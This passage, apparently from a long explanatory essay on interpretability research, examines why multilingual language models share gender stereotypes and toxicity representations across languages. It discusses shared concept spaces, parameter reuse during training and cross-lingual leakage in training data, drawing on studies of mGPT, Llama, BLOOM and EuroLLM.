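FF(x) = Σ_j a_j v_j, with a_j = σ(k_j · x)

Neuron j has a key vector k_j, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector v_j, which determines what it adds to the model's internal vector. The function σ passes large positive numbers through and maps negative ones to nearly zero. If x points in the direction of k_j, the activation a_j is large and the layer adds a lot of v_j. The model scores a possible next word t by taking the inner product of its final vector with an output vector u_t. If we ignore later layers, neuron j therefore adds a_j(v_j · u_t) to the score of t.

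A neuron in this formula can link languages through both its input and its output. On the input side, k_j · x must be large for toxic prompts in many languages, so the vectors for those prompts must be similar along k_j. On the output side, v_j · u_t must be large for toxic words in many languages. Li and colleagues call this combination dual multilinguality.

To find such neurons, they trained a linear probe to detect toxic comments in English and picked the 100 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. They then kept the 36 whose neurons had positive average activations while the model continued English prompts likely to elicit toxic text. Both steps used only English data. mGPT has 196,608 neurons (24 layers of 8,192), so the 36 are about one in 5,500.

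Some of the 36 value vectors nevertheless promoted related words in several languages at once. One raised the scores of words for sex in English, Spanish, Russian and Italian, among others. The neurons also had positive activations for toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages tested. Lowering all 36 activations by a fixed amount reduced the average toxicity of the model's continuations across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the activations of just four neurons related to sex made continuations of "I want to" obscene in English, Chinese, French and Spanish.

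The training experiment used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model so that the better of two continuations becomes more probable relative to the worse. Li and colleagues trained on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, then sampled 25 continuations for each test prompt. Averaged over 17 languages, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Activations of the 36 neurons also fell in all the languages, which suggests that the training works at least partly by making them less active.

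The drop was proportionally smaller in larger models, from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya-23 8B. Li and colleagues attribute this to a training method that changed less than 2% of these models' parameters. In mGPT, the continuations also became somewhat less fluent.

If the mechanism depends on similar input vectors, English training should work best in languages whose vectors lie close to the English ones. The team tested this with sentence retrieval, using 200 translated prompts. They measured how often the English vector most similar to a sentence in another language belonged to its translation, and averaged the results over layers. Retrieval accuracy had a correlation of 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation between languages. Romance and Germanic languages ranked highest on both measures, and Hindi,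 Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls in toxicity. But those four also had the least training text of the 17 languages. A model that has seen little Korean may have poor vectors for Korean and also respond less to training for other reasons, so the correlation can't establish that similar vectors cause the larger falls.

### From toxicity to stereotypes

One of the value vectors that Li and colleagues print, from a neuron in layer 13, promotes "girls", "femmes", "vrouwen", "kvinnor" and similar words in German, Russian and Greek. In this model, then, a single neuron pushes the output towards female words in many languages. That is half of what a shared gender axis needs, and it makes it plausible that the model stores social attributes once for all languages, as it does other concepts. The neuron came up in a search for toxicity, presumably because much obscene text is about women.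 Suppressing it could make ordinary mentions of women rarer, which a toxicity score would not measure.

The remedy for toxicity carries over to gender bias less well than the mechanism does. Many toxic words are toxic in almost any sentence, so lowering the neurons that promote them removes most of the harm. "She" is harmless by itself, but the model shows a stereotype when it makes "she" more likely than "he" after "the nurse said that" and less likely after "the engineer said that". In the notation above, the stereotype is a difference in a_j between the two contexts, not the size of a_j. Setting the neuron to zero would remove that difference, but would also make "she" less likely after "my mother said that". A targeted edit would have to change how the neuron responds to occupations without changing how it responds to "mother".

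Stereotypes probably also vary more from place to place than the most common obscenities do. Even for toxicity, Li and colleagues did not analyse how much their training reduced insults specific to one culture. Success with one kind of harm does not reliably predict success with others. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which preference tuning, mostly in English, did little to make models refuse malicious requests in other languages.

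### Neutral concepts or English ones

The shared concepts could be equally close to all languages, or they could be English concepts that the model also uses for other languages. Most evidence that they are closer to English comes from a technique called the logit lens. It applies the model's final step, which turns vectors into word probabilities, to a vector from an earlier layer, so researchers can see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

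Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the lens on Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They gave it tasks with a single obvious answer, such as translating the French "fleur" into Chinese. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, no sensible word stood out through layer 40. From layer 41 to 70, the most likely word was the English "flower", although neither the question nor the answer was in English. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers.

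Wendler and colleagues describe a concept space that is closer to English words than to words in other languages. They reject the idea that the model translates into English first, because most of each middle-layer vector lies in directions that have little effect on the next word. The lens can show English even if the concept is neutral, provided that English words have a stronger link to the concept, as an example with invented numbers shows. The first number in each vector encodes a concept and the second encodes the language, with positive values for Chinese. A middle-layer vector of (1, 0) therefore has no language component. If the output vector is (0.9, −0.4) for "flower" and (0.6, 0.8) for the Chinese word, their scores are 0.9 and 0.6, and the lens shows the English word. When late layers add 1 to the second number of the middle-layer vector, the scores become 0.5 and 1.4, and the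 model answers in Chinese.

Which language the middle layers lean toward depends on the training data. Wu and colleagues found that the logit lens shows mostly English in the middle layers of the Llama models when they process Chinese, and mostly Chinese in those of Baichuan-2 when it processes English. In BLOOM they saw no clearly dominant language, although the model's representations of translations were still close together.

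In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested this by training their own models. They trained four 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with the English share ranging from 90% down to 20%, and a fifth on equal parts of the other four languages, without English. They then broke each model's feed-forward layers into sparse features and scored how evenly each feature was active across languages, from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature equally active in all. In every mixture, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the end. In the model without English, it peaked in layers 5 and 6. The score doesn't depend on what a feature means, so features for punctuation would count as multilingual too. But the result is strong evidence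 that a shared middle region doesn't depend on English.

The two versions are therefore compatible. Shared concepts form without English, and they lean towards whichever language dominates the training text. But the two versions predict different biases. In the invented example, each language's text by itself would put "nurse" at 1.5 on the gender axis in English and at 0.2 in language B. If concepts are neutral and the shared position is an average weighted by the amount of text, "nurse" will sit at 1.37 in both languages of a model trained on 90% English, and at 0.46 if English makes up only 20%. English-speaking users of the second model would get a milder stereotype than English text contains. If concepts are instead basically English, the position in B should stay near 1.5 even when the model has seen plenty of text in B with a weaker stereotype.

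The two versions also have different implications for correcting bias. If the concepts are neutral, engineers should be able to estimate the gender axis in any well-represented language and use it equally well in all the others. If the concepts lean toward English, an axis estimated in English should transfer best, though in a model like Baichuan-2 the best source should be Chinese.

None of these experiments measured stereotypes. Wendler and colleagues leave the effect of the English lean on bias to future work, and Dumas and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that Western biases may spread through the shared concept space. The lean toward English may have little to do with meaning. In Qian and Scherrer's experiment, the vector that switched Gemma's output to English worked equally well no matter which sentence it came from, and it took effect a layer before any content did. A preference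 for English words that doesn't depend on content would not necessarily bring English associations with it.

### Why a shared space does not fix the positions

In terms of the sum at the start, the position of "nurse" on a shared axis g in language L, once we subtract the language mean, is

s_L(nurse) = c(nurse) · g + r_L(nurse) · g

The second term can differ between languages even when translations are close. In the invented example, "nurse" is (1.5, 3) in English and (0.2, 3) in B. The cosine between these vectors is 0.92, compared with 0.80 between English "nurse" and B's "woman". A retrieval test would therefore match the two words for "nurse" correctly, although the English one is strongly stereotyped and B's is almost neutral. In a real model with thousands of dimensions, the gender component can be a much smaller part of the whole vector, so overall similarity constrains it even less.

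If the r terms were zero, "nurse" would have the same position in every language. A fully shared space would then explain why the positions agree, but not why nurses come out as female. That depends on c(nurse) · g, which the model learns from text. Suppose a model with a perfect concept space were trained on text in which nurses were men as often as women and did not differ from other workers in any gendered way. It would have one gender axis for all its languages, but nothing in the text would move "nurse" away from the middle of that axis.

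## Second explanation: training rewards reusing parameters across languages

The second explanation is that a model learns similar vectors for "femme" and "woman" because this takes fewer parameters than representing them separately. Training rewards the model only for predicting words, with no explicit reward for making these vectors similar. A shared concept space describes where French and English representations of gender might overlap, but doesn't explain how the overlap develops.

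### How reuse lowers the loss

Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and must handle two languages (the numbers here are invented). Handling either language well takes 600 neurons: 400 for what the languages have in common, such as telling women from men, and 200 for that language's own spelling and grammar. Two separate sets would take 1,200 neurons, more than the layer has. If the languages share the common part, they take 800, and the remaining 200 can improve other predictions. In a layer of 2,000 neurons, both arrangements fit, so the saving matters less.

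Each training step changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the current error. If a neuron that helps predict "she" in English happens to respond weakly to French sentences about women, training on French text will strengthen that response, because this reduces the error sooner than training another neuron to do the same job. The neuron then learns from text in both languages. This second advantage, speed, would exist even if the model had spare capacity.

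### Cutting the links between languages

Early work attributed transfer between languages to word fragments that look the same in several of them, such as "Paris" or "DNA". In *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, K, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed these fragments by shifting every character of English Wikipedia to an unused part of the Unicode table. The resulting "Fake-English" kept the grammar and statistics of English but shared no characters with any other language. They pretrained small bilingual versions of BERT on Fake-English plus Spanish, Hindi or Russian, trained them in Fake-English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and tested them in the second language. Guessing would score 33%. Replacing ordinary English with Fake-English lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points in Spanish, 0.5 in Hindi and 0.7 in Russian.

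Scrambling the word order of the pretraining text reduced accuracy far more. At the highest level of scrambling, accuracy fell from 70.9% to 62.5% in Spanish and from 59.6% to 43.1% in Hindi. When the second language's text kept only its word frequencies, accuracy was close to chance. The models therefore relied on similar structure rather than similar spelling. These figures measure how well a skill transfers, which is an indirect sign of alignment.

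Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, went on to separate the parameters themselves. Their bilingual models had eight layers, and they gave each language its own copy of the lower ones. On the same kind of sentence task, again taught in English, the accuracies in percent were:

| What the two languages did not share | French | Russian | Chinese |
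| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| Vocabulary | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| Layers 1–3 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Layers 1–6 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| Layers 1–6 and word vectors | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

Wu, Conneau and colleagues suggest that a model uses less of its "capacity budget" by aligning texts of similar meaning. That would explain the pattern, because training would favour similar vectors from separate lower layers only if the shared layers above them could then use one computation for both languages instead of two. With six layers separated, only two shared layers remain. But the experiment removed opportunities to reuse weights without varying how scarce the weights were, so it can't show that scarcity is the reason.

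Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, did vary scarcity. They trained a tiny BERT on a simplified English New Testament and a copy of it with entirely separate tokens, then repeated the training with a model twelve times as wide. Their score averages how often a word or sentence has its counterpart in the other language as its nearest neighbour. They also cut other links, including the position vectors that encode where a token stands in the sentence:

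| Change | Tiny model | Wide model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position vectors | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Also separate special tokens, and no random words from the other language | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Reversed word order in one language | 0.01 | not reported |

Spare capacity alone reduced alignment only modestly, and didn't reduce sentence retrieval from the eighth layer at all. Its effect became decisive once the languages had separate position vectors. Every version fitted its training text well, so poor training doesn't explain the lack of alignment. The reversed-order result is just as important, because the tiny model failed to align two languages with identical vocabulary statistics even though its limited capacity favoured sharing parameters. Limited capacity encourages reuse only where training can find the correspondence between languages.

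The argument doesn't fit the wide model well, because most of the alignment there appeared after the model had begun to overfit, when it was unlikely to be short of capacity. Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, may explain this later alignment. Dufter and Schütze used it, as most training does, and two copies of the same circuit add twice as much to the penalty as one.

### Neurons that merge during training

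If training rewards reusing parameters across languages, we should be able to see reuse develop during pretraining. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed BLOOM-560M through pretraining, checked the main results on BLOOM-7B1, and trained a 257-million-parameter model on 16 languages to get more frequent checkpoints. For each of 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", they took sentences with and without that sense and machine-translated them. For every neuron and language, they scored how well the neuron's activation distinguished the two sets of sentences, then compared the scores between languages.

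In BLOOM-560M, the agreement was weak at step 1,000, rose substantially by step 100,000 and then barely changed up to step 400,000. By then, any two languages shared about a sixth of their 500 best neurons for a concept. The overlap expected by chance is well under 1%, since the model has roughly 100,000 such neurons. The shared neurons were concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24. Over the same period, the input language became harder to identify from the early and middle layers.

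Riemenschneider and Frank also activated the 500 "earthquake" neurons they had found with Spanish text and had the model generate text from an empty prompt. At step 10,000 it generated text about earthquakes mainly in Spanish, and at step 400,000 mainly in English. By then the neurons were evidently no longer tied to Spanish. It is less clear whether they worked equally well for all languages, because an empty prompt doesn't specify a language and English was the most common language in training. Neurons found with Swahili text produced hardly any Swahili at any checkpoint.

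Overlap between the neurons identified in two languages doesn't prove that the model uses the shared neurons in both. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) tests this causally for facts in bilingual models. Disabling neurons identified for a fact in one language impaired recall of that fact in the other language more than disabling the neurons for a different fact did.

Newer work suggests that concept spaces merge across languages very early in training. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) repeated the concept-averaging test of Dumas and colleagues at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, which was trained on 4 trillion tokens. They never included the output language in the averages. The averages worked from early in training, and for Russian and Chinese output they worked at least as well as a vector taken from English alone. Körner and colleagues conclude that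 separate concept spaces do not strongly precede the shared one.

That seems to contradict the BLOOM result, but the first EuroLLM checkpoint comes after about 48 billion tokens, and a language-specific stage could have ended by then. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, found alignment between English and Finnish after 5,000 of 95,367 steps, or about 10 billion tokens. Their 1.4-billion-parameter models aligned the two languages about equally well whether translated sentence pairs made up 5% of the training text or none of it. This is good evidence that alignment doesn't require translated pairs, although some translations may have remained in the ordinary web text after filtering.

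Leino and Tiedemann also counted neurons whose activation indicates the input language. The count fell quickly at first, then rose for the rest of training without levelling off. Under simple compression, it would have kept falling. The rise is compatible with the merging Riemenschneider and Frank found, since that merging was in the middle layers and the most language-specific neurons were in the first and last. But if compression is compatible with both more and fewer language-specific neurons, counting them is a poor test of it.

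The early timing is also evidence against the version of the argument in which models merge languages once they run out of capacity. A model that has seen 1% of its training text has probably not filled its capacity. Faster learning is a better explanation for sharing at that stage, because a neuron that learns from two languages at once improves more quickly.

A rival account attributes sharing to the training data instead of the model's size. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of about 2 million parameters on invented facts in two artificial languages. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language they had learned them in, but recall in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Cross-language recall was worst when the language of a sentence helped predict the answer, as it does if Spanish texts mention more Spanish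 cities. Balancing the answers between the languages improved this recall without adding any translated facts. Models of similar size can therefore merge or separate their languages depending on their training data. For bias, this implies that languages should share gender representations most readily where their texts have the same gender associations.

### Whether larger models share less

If models share parameters across languages because they have too few, larger models should share less. Dufter and Schütze's result fits this prediction, but most others do not. In K and colleagues' twelve-layer models, the gap between accuracy in Fake-English and in Russian shrank from 18.9 points at 4 million parameters to 13.3 at 133 million, and was 14.2 at 283 million. Adding layers while holding the total near 136 million parameters narrowed the gap more, from 21.6 points with one layer to 11.3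 with 24.

Sharing does not drop in later models either, as Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model shows. The evidence closest to bias comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which found that sparse features for toxicity overlapped across languages somewhat more, and more stably, in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen3-1.7B. For subject–verb agreement, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports that similarity between languages rises with model size in some families and flattens in others. However, greater internal sharing may not carry over to behaviour. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) found that larger models such as Gemma 2 27B answered more accurately but were little more consistent across languages.

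So the simple prediction fails over the range of sizes people use. The capacity argument could still hold if none of these models has capacity to spare. Dufter and Schütze's wide model had well over a hundred parameters for each word of its training text, whereas EuroLLM-1.7B was trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter. An 8-billion-parameter model may be just as short of capacity as a smaller one, and better at finding what languages have in common. This is a reasonable defense, but it leaves the theory with no prediction about size that anyone could check on a commercial model. No study appears to have compared gender axes across model sizes.

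### Well-resourced languages and similar ones

Having little training text in a language should affect sharing in two opposing ways. The language contributes little to the loss, so the model gains little from giving it separate neurons and should rely heavily on shared ones. But the model also has few chances to learn how the language's words connect to those shared neurons. The second effect seems to be stronger. Körner and colleagues found that inserting averaged concepts improved translation most into English, less into Chinese and least into Russian, which is also the order of the languages' shares of EuroLLM's training text. In Qwen3-32B, the persona directions were likewise closer to the English one for languages with a lot of web text.

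Similarity between languages has a separate effect, and English, French and Spanish are both similar and well resourced. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that grammatical mechanisms transfer more between languages with similar structure. In BLOOM, four Dravidian languages aligned closely although each has its own script. By contrast, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) traced most of the overlap in agreement features between Hindi and other BLOOM languages to punctuation and brackets.

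Neither factor fully explains the overlap. In the model that Harrasse and colleagues trained on 20% English, features specific to the other languages overlapped with one another by 89% on average, but with English by only 77%, even though English was not short of training text. Chinese and Arabic also overlapped more than French and German did.

### When stereotypes form

Bias also appears early in training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints of several models on English stereotype benchmarks. In OLMo 2 1B, bias scores rose most sharply within the first 130,000 steps, about 6.8% of pretraining, and then levelled off. From step 2,000, the model's preferences correlated with how often the stereotyped words occur together in its training text.

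Stereotypes and shared concepts thus both form in the first part of training, but no one appears to have tracked the two in the same multilingual model. The order matters because if the languages' gender axes merge before the stereotypes form, anything the model learns about nurses from English text is stored directly in neurons that other languages use. If the stereotypes form first, each language already has its own position for "nurse" on its gender axis, and these positions have to be reconciled when the axes merge.

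### How this fits with a shared concept space

Parameter reuse may explain why training produces the common gender axis that the other explanation places in a shared concept space, so both explanations can be true. Reuse is not the only possible cause, though. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained separately on single languages also develop geometries that researchers can align.

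Reuse also suggests which parts of a representation should merge. In the earlier sum, r_L(w) is whatever is peculiar to word w in language L. Training should shrink it where it doesn't improve predictions and keep it where it does. Telling women from men is useful in every language, so the axis should merge. The position of "nurse" is another matter if the texts disagree. Take the invented positions again, 1.5 in English and 0.2 in language B. Let n stand for the amount of text in B and λ for the cost of storing a separate position. As a rough model, suppose training picks the position s in B that minimises

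n(s − 0.2)² + λ(s − 1.5)², which gives s = (0.2n + 1.5λ)/(n + λ)

When n is nine times λ, "nurse" is at 0.33 in B, close to what B's own text implies. When n is a ninth of λ, it is at 1.37, so speakers of B get an almost entirely English stereotype. A language should therefore inherit stereotypes if it has little text but keep its own if it has plenty, even on a shared axis. A larger model has more capacity and so a smaller λ, which means its stereotypes should differ more between languages even if its gender axes do not.

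## Third explanation: the training text repeats the same stereotypes in every language

If English and French text associate nursing with women equally strongly, a model can put "nurse" at the same place on the gender axis in both languages without transferring anything from one language to the other. The texts may share this association because the societies hold similar stereotypes and each language's text records them independently. Alternatively, the stereotypes of one language, usually English, may enter the others through translations, mixed-language pages and stray English text. If engineers removed English from the training data, French stereotypes would stay the same in the first case and weaken in the second.

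### Similar societies, similar text

Women do most of the nursing and unpaid childcare in nearly every country, and men hold most of the senior posts. Writers in Seoul, Warsaw and Lima who have never read one another will therefore often use words for "nurse" near words for "she". A model can learn the association from any one of their languages.

Lewis and Lupyan (2020), in *Gender stereotypes are reflected in the distributional structure of 25 languages*, measured how strongly text associates men with careers and women with family. For each language, they used word vectors from two models trained only on that language, one on Wikipedia and one on film and television subtitles. The score is higher when male words such as "brother" lie closer to career words such as "salary", and female words lie closer to family words such as "wedding". They compared these scores with results from more than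 650,000 people on the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words when "male" shares a key with "career" and when it shares one with "family".

Speakers of languages with a stronger association in their text also showed a stronger association on the test. The correlation was 0.48 across 25 languages for Wikipedia (confidence interval 0.11 to 0.74) and 0.50 across 20 languages for subtitles, so text accounts for about a quarter of the variation in test results between languages. A country's median age predicted its test results better (0.61), so a third factor may influence both the text and the people.

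Many subtitles are translations of English-language films, and many Wikipedia articles are also translations, so these corpora are not fully independent. But if the stereotypes in every language were simply copied from English, the remaining differences between languages would be noise and would not correlate with what each language's speakers believe. The correlation therefore supports the first version for at least part of the association, unless exposure to English-language media shapes both the text and the speakers' beliefs.

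The study gives one number per language, so it doesn't show whether "engineer", "nurse" and "judge" fall in the same order in Polish as in Korean. Other evidence suggests some differences. In languages with more paired job titles like "waiter" and "waitress", occupation words are more strongly associated with one gender (a correlation of 0.77 in Wikipedia text). "Secretary" has a stronger gender association in Italian, which has separate male and female forms, than in English.

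### Why similar text gives matching geometry

Similar text does more than produce similar scores. It can give two separately trained models nearly the same arrangement of vectors. In slightly simplified form, word-vector methods choose vectors so that the inner product of words i and j matches a number M_ij, which measures how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. With the vectors as the rows of a matrix X, this means

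X Xᵀ = M

Suppose the words of another language have exactly the same co-occurrence pattern as their English translations. Their vectors Y then satisfy Y Yᵀ = M as well. Two sets of vectors with the same inner products have the same lengths and the same angles between them, so one set is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other:

Y = XQ, where QQᵀ = I

Each model starts from random numbers, so the text does not determine Q. Researchers can find Q after training from a list of word pairs with the same meaning. They choose the Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖² among all matrices with QQᵀ = I. The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

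Language C in the invented table near the start is a copy of this kind. Swapping the two numbers in each English vector turns "woman" from (2, 1) into (1, 2) and "nurse" from (1.5, 3) into (3, 1.5). In both languages, the inner product of "nurse" with "woman" is 6 and with "man" is 0. In language B, where "nurse" is almost neutral, they are 3.4 and 2.6, so no rotation can turn English into B.

Q acts on the gender axis as well as on the words. The position of a word x on the new axis gQ is

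(xQ) · (gQ) = x · g

which is its old position. Similar text therefore fixes where "nurse" falls on the gender axis but leaves the direction of the axis free. If Q were a random rotation, the two languages' axes would be nearly at right angles. Yet the leading English and French gender directions in multilingual BERT lie much closer together than that, and nobody rotated anything to get this result.

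The data explanation accounts well for shared stereotype positions and for why researchers can line up two axes after training. Its main weakness is that it doesn't explain why one model uses nearly the same axis for both languages from the outset. Something else has to keep Q close to the identity, and the obvious candidate is the parameters that the languages share. Similar text could still help indirectly, as Blum and colleagues' experiments with artificial languages suggest.

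The derivation covers simple word vectors, but the result carries over to transformers reasonably well. Wu, Conneau and colleagues, who tested which layers languages need to share, also trained BERT models on single languages and found that a rotation could align them well enough to match words and sentences with their translations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to convert one model's text vectors into another's without showing it the same text from both. The converted vectors had cosine similarities of up to 0.92 with the true ones. The network isn't limited to rotations, and they trained it on English text, so the result is better evidence that models converge than that languages do.

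Good alignment between two languages, like closeness between translations, is weak evidence about whether they share any particular stereotype. The rotation that aligns them minimises the total error across the whole vocabulary, and in a vocabulary of 10,000 words, shifting 50 occupations along the gender axis barely changes that total.

### How English stereotypes could enter other languages

One argument for the second version is that much of the world's text began in English. Publishers translate American novels, broadcasters subtitle American series, and newspapers rewrite stories from English-language news agencies. If the nurses in a novel are women, they are still women in the Finnish edition. Machine translation can also add a stereotype that the original lacks. A system translating "the nurse" into Spanish has to choose between "el enfermero" and "la enfermera", and tends to pick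 the form that is more common in its training data. Stereotypes can also spread through names, because the same politicians and film stars appear in the news in many languages, often with the same spelling.

In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) ran a language detector over six supposedly English corpora and found between 300,000 and 406 million non-English tokens in each. They then read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were entirely in another language, and the next largest group mixed English with another language. Some contained translations, always between English and one other language.

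Even small amounts of foreign text had an effect. Other languages made up only 0.78% of the training text of RoBERTa, an "English" model, yet its performance in a language correlated with how much of that language it had seen (0.51 to 0.69, depending on the task). A little English in a Hindi corpus might likewise teach a model some English associations. Blevins and Zettlemoyer did not measure contamination in that direction, but it is probably greater because English is so common on the web. Their findings also mean that "monolingual" models trained on web text are rarely monolingual, which makes them imperfect baselines.

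*Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023) looked for accidental bilingual text in the 780 billion tokens used to train Google's PaLM. About 1.4% of the natural-language training examples contained more than one language, and they included over 30 million translated pairs between English and 44 other languages. If a pair averages 50 tokens, the pairs total about 1.5 billion tokens, only 0.2% of the training data.

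Neither study covers translations that appear without their originals, which may be the largest channel for passing stereotypes between languages. A search for bilingual passages misses a novel translated into Finnish, for example, if there is no English beside it. Leino and Tiedemann found that English and Finnish align without translated pairs, so models may not need such pairs to develop a shared axis. But translations that stand alone could still determine where words fall on that axis.

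### Measuring leakage

Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual large language models leak human stereotypes across language boundaries*, tried to detect foreign stereotypes in a model's output. They asked people in the United States, Russia, China and India to rate social groups on 16 pairs of traits, such as cold or warm and poor or wealthy, and kept the answers of the 151 people who passed their quality checks. They then measured the same associations in multilingual BERT, mT5 and GPT-3.5. For Chinese, their regression was

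M_zh = α_en H_en + α_ru H_ru + α_zh H_zh + α_hi H_hi + β L_zh + constant

Here M_zh holds the multilingual model's associations in Chinese, each H holds one country's survey ratings, and L_zh holds the associations of a BERT model trained only on Chinese. If α_en is positive, the multilingual model's Chinese associations resemble American opinion more closely than one would predict from Chinese opinion and the Chinese-only model. Cao and colleagues count this as leakage from English.

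Of the 36 possible flows (12 ordered pairs of languages in three models), 12 were statistically significant. Seven of these were in GPT-3.5, where English stereotypes reached all three other languages. The effects were small, with coefficients of at most about 0.02, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for the single-language models. The strongest flow ran from Hindi to Chinese in multilingual BERT and from Chinese to Hindi in mT5, and translated English text can't easily explain either.

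The regression can also indicate leakage where there is none. Suppose that Chinese text alone determines the model's Chinese associations, and that American ratings have a correlation of 0.6 with them because the two societies think alike. Suppose also that the Chinese survey and the Chinese-only model both measure these associations with independent errors that vary as much as the associations themselves. A regression on these two measures and the American ratings then gives α_en = 0.26 although nothing has leaked, because the American ratings contain information about the Chinese associations that the two noisy measures miss.

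Both assumptions are plausible. For groups that the team expected people to view similarly everywhere, such as housewives and software engineers, survey responses correlated at 0.60 on average across languages, which supports the first version. Some groups had as few as five raters per language, so the errors could be large.

Groups that societies see differently are more informative, because similarity between societies can't explain an association that one of them doesn't hold. Respondents in China rated immigrants quite favourably, but GPT-3.5, when prompted in Chinese, associated them more with traits such as "threatening" and "dishonest", in line with Russian and American ratings. None of the 34 American respondents chose VDV soldiers, Russia's airborne troops, as a familiar group, but GPT-3.5, when prompted in English, associated them with being confident, traditional, competitive and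 threatening, as Russians do. English-language reporting on the Russian army could have supplied those traits directly. The researchers also picked out these examples after seeing the results.

Stereotypes can also spread between countries before anyone writes them down. On average, 39% of the respondents from Russia, China and India used American social media. If American media shape the opinions that people in India write in Hindi, the text records local opinions with a foreign origin, which makes the two versions harder to tell apart.

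### Training with and without other languages

Training the same model with and without the other languages tests directly for leakage. Nie, Fromm and colleagues did this in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024), using six models of about 2.7 billion parameters. They trained five of them on 52 billion tokens of one language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish) and the sixth on the same total, split equally among the five languages. They machine-translated CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, and had speakers of each language check samples of the CrowS-Pairs translations.

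In all five languages, the multilingual model's CrowS-Pairs score was closer to the unbiased 50% than the single-language model's. On BBQ, the multilingual model was much better at answering "unknown" when the scene didn't give enough information to answer the question, but slightly worse at answering when it did.

This is hard to reconcile with the leakage account, at least the version in which foreign stereotypes add to local ones. It doesn't fit simple mixing well either. If multilingual training averaged the five languages' stereotypes, the score should have risen in the languages with the mildest bias and fallen in those with the strongest, but it fell in all five. An average can't be lower than every number that goes into it, so something other than mixing must have reduced the scores.

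The most likely cause is that the multilingual model was weaker. It was trained on 10.4 billion tokens in each language, a fifth as much as the single-language models. On Belebele, a reading test with four answer options where guessing would score 25%, it scored between 27.0% and 30.0%, compared with 31.7% to 35.3% for the single-language models. A model that barely understands a passage has little opportunity to apply a stereotype to it, and answering "unknown" often would produce the BBQ pattern. Single-language models trained on 10.4 billion tokens each would have been a better comparison, but Nie and colleagues did not train any.

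The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding languages doesn't always increase measured bias, but it provides little evidence about whether stereotypes move between languages. Testing that would require checking, pair by pair, whether the multilingual model's French preferences are closer to the English model's than the French model's preferences are, because total measured bias can fall even as preferences on individual pairs converge. The benchmarks also come from the United States, so they would miss a stereotype that entered English from Italian.

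*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias* (2025) found the opposite in multilingual versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. These versions showed more gender stereotyping than single-language baselines, even in English, and the increase was larger in every other language tested. It was largest in languages with little text and in those whose grammar marks gender throughout the vocabulary. The results may differ because these models extend an English original to more languages, whereas Nie and colleagues gave five languages equal weight from the start. Languages added to a finished English model might well inherit its stereotypes, but that wouldn't explain why the bias also grew in English.

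### Agreement in 30 languages

*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence that models' stereotypes agree across languages. The team tested 24 models in 30 European languages. They machine-translated 3,565 English sentences, such as "I am emotional", each tied to one of 16 stereotypes about men or women. Where the translation marks the speaker's gender, they compared the probabilities of the masculine and feminine forms. Where it doesn't, they added a phrase such as "he said" or "she said". Because the models' overall bias toward masculine forms varies by language, the team ranked the 16 stereotypes within each language from most to least masculine.

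Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently across models and languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are strong, tough, professional and leaders. The exceptions were also mostly shared by many languages. Sentences meant to express the stereotype of men as sexual leaned feminine, probably because so much text sexualises women.

Larger models had stronger stereotypes, and models generally had stronger ones in languages that they officially support. The second result is some evidence against the idea that English stereotypes transfer at full strength to languages with little training text. A model that handles Maltese poorly seems to have weak associations in Maltese, but its poor performance could also hide associations transferred from English.

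This agreement fits both versions of the data explanation equally well. Suppose a share t of the French training text derives from English, and the rest reflects what French writers think. Let a be the position of "nurse" that the French writers' own text implies, and let the English position be 1.5, as in the earlier example. The position that a model learns from the whole French corpus is then roughly

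s = (1 − t)a + 1.5t

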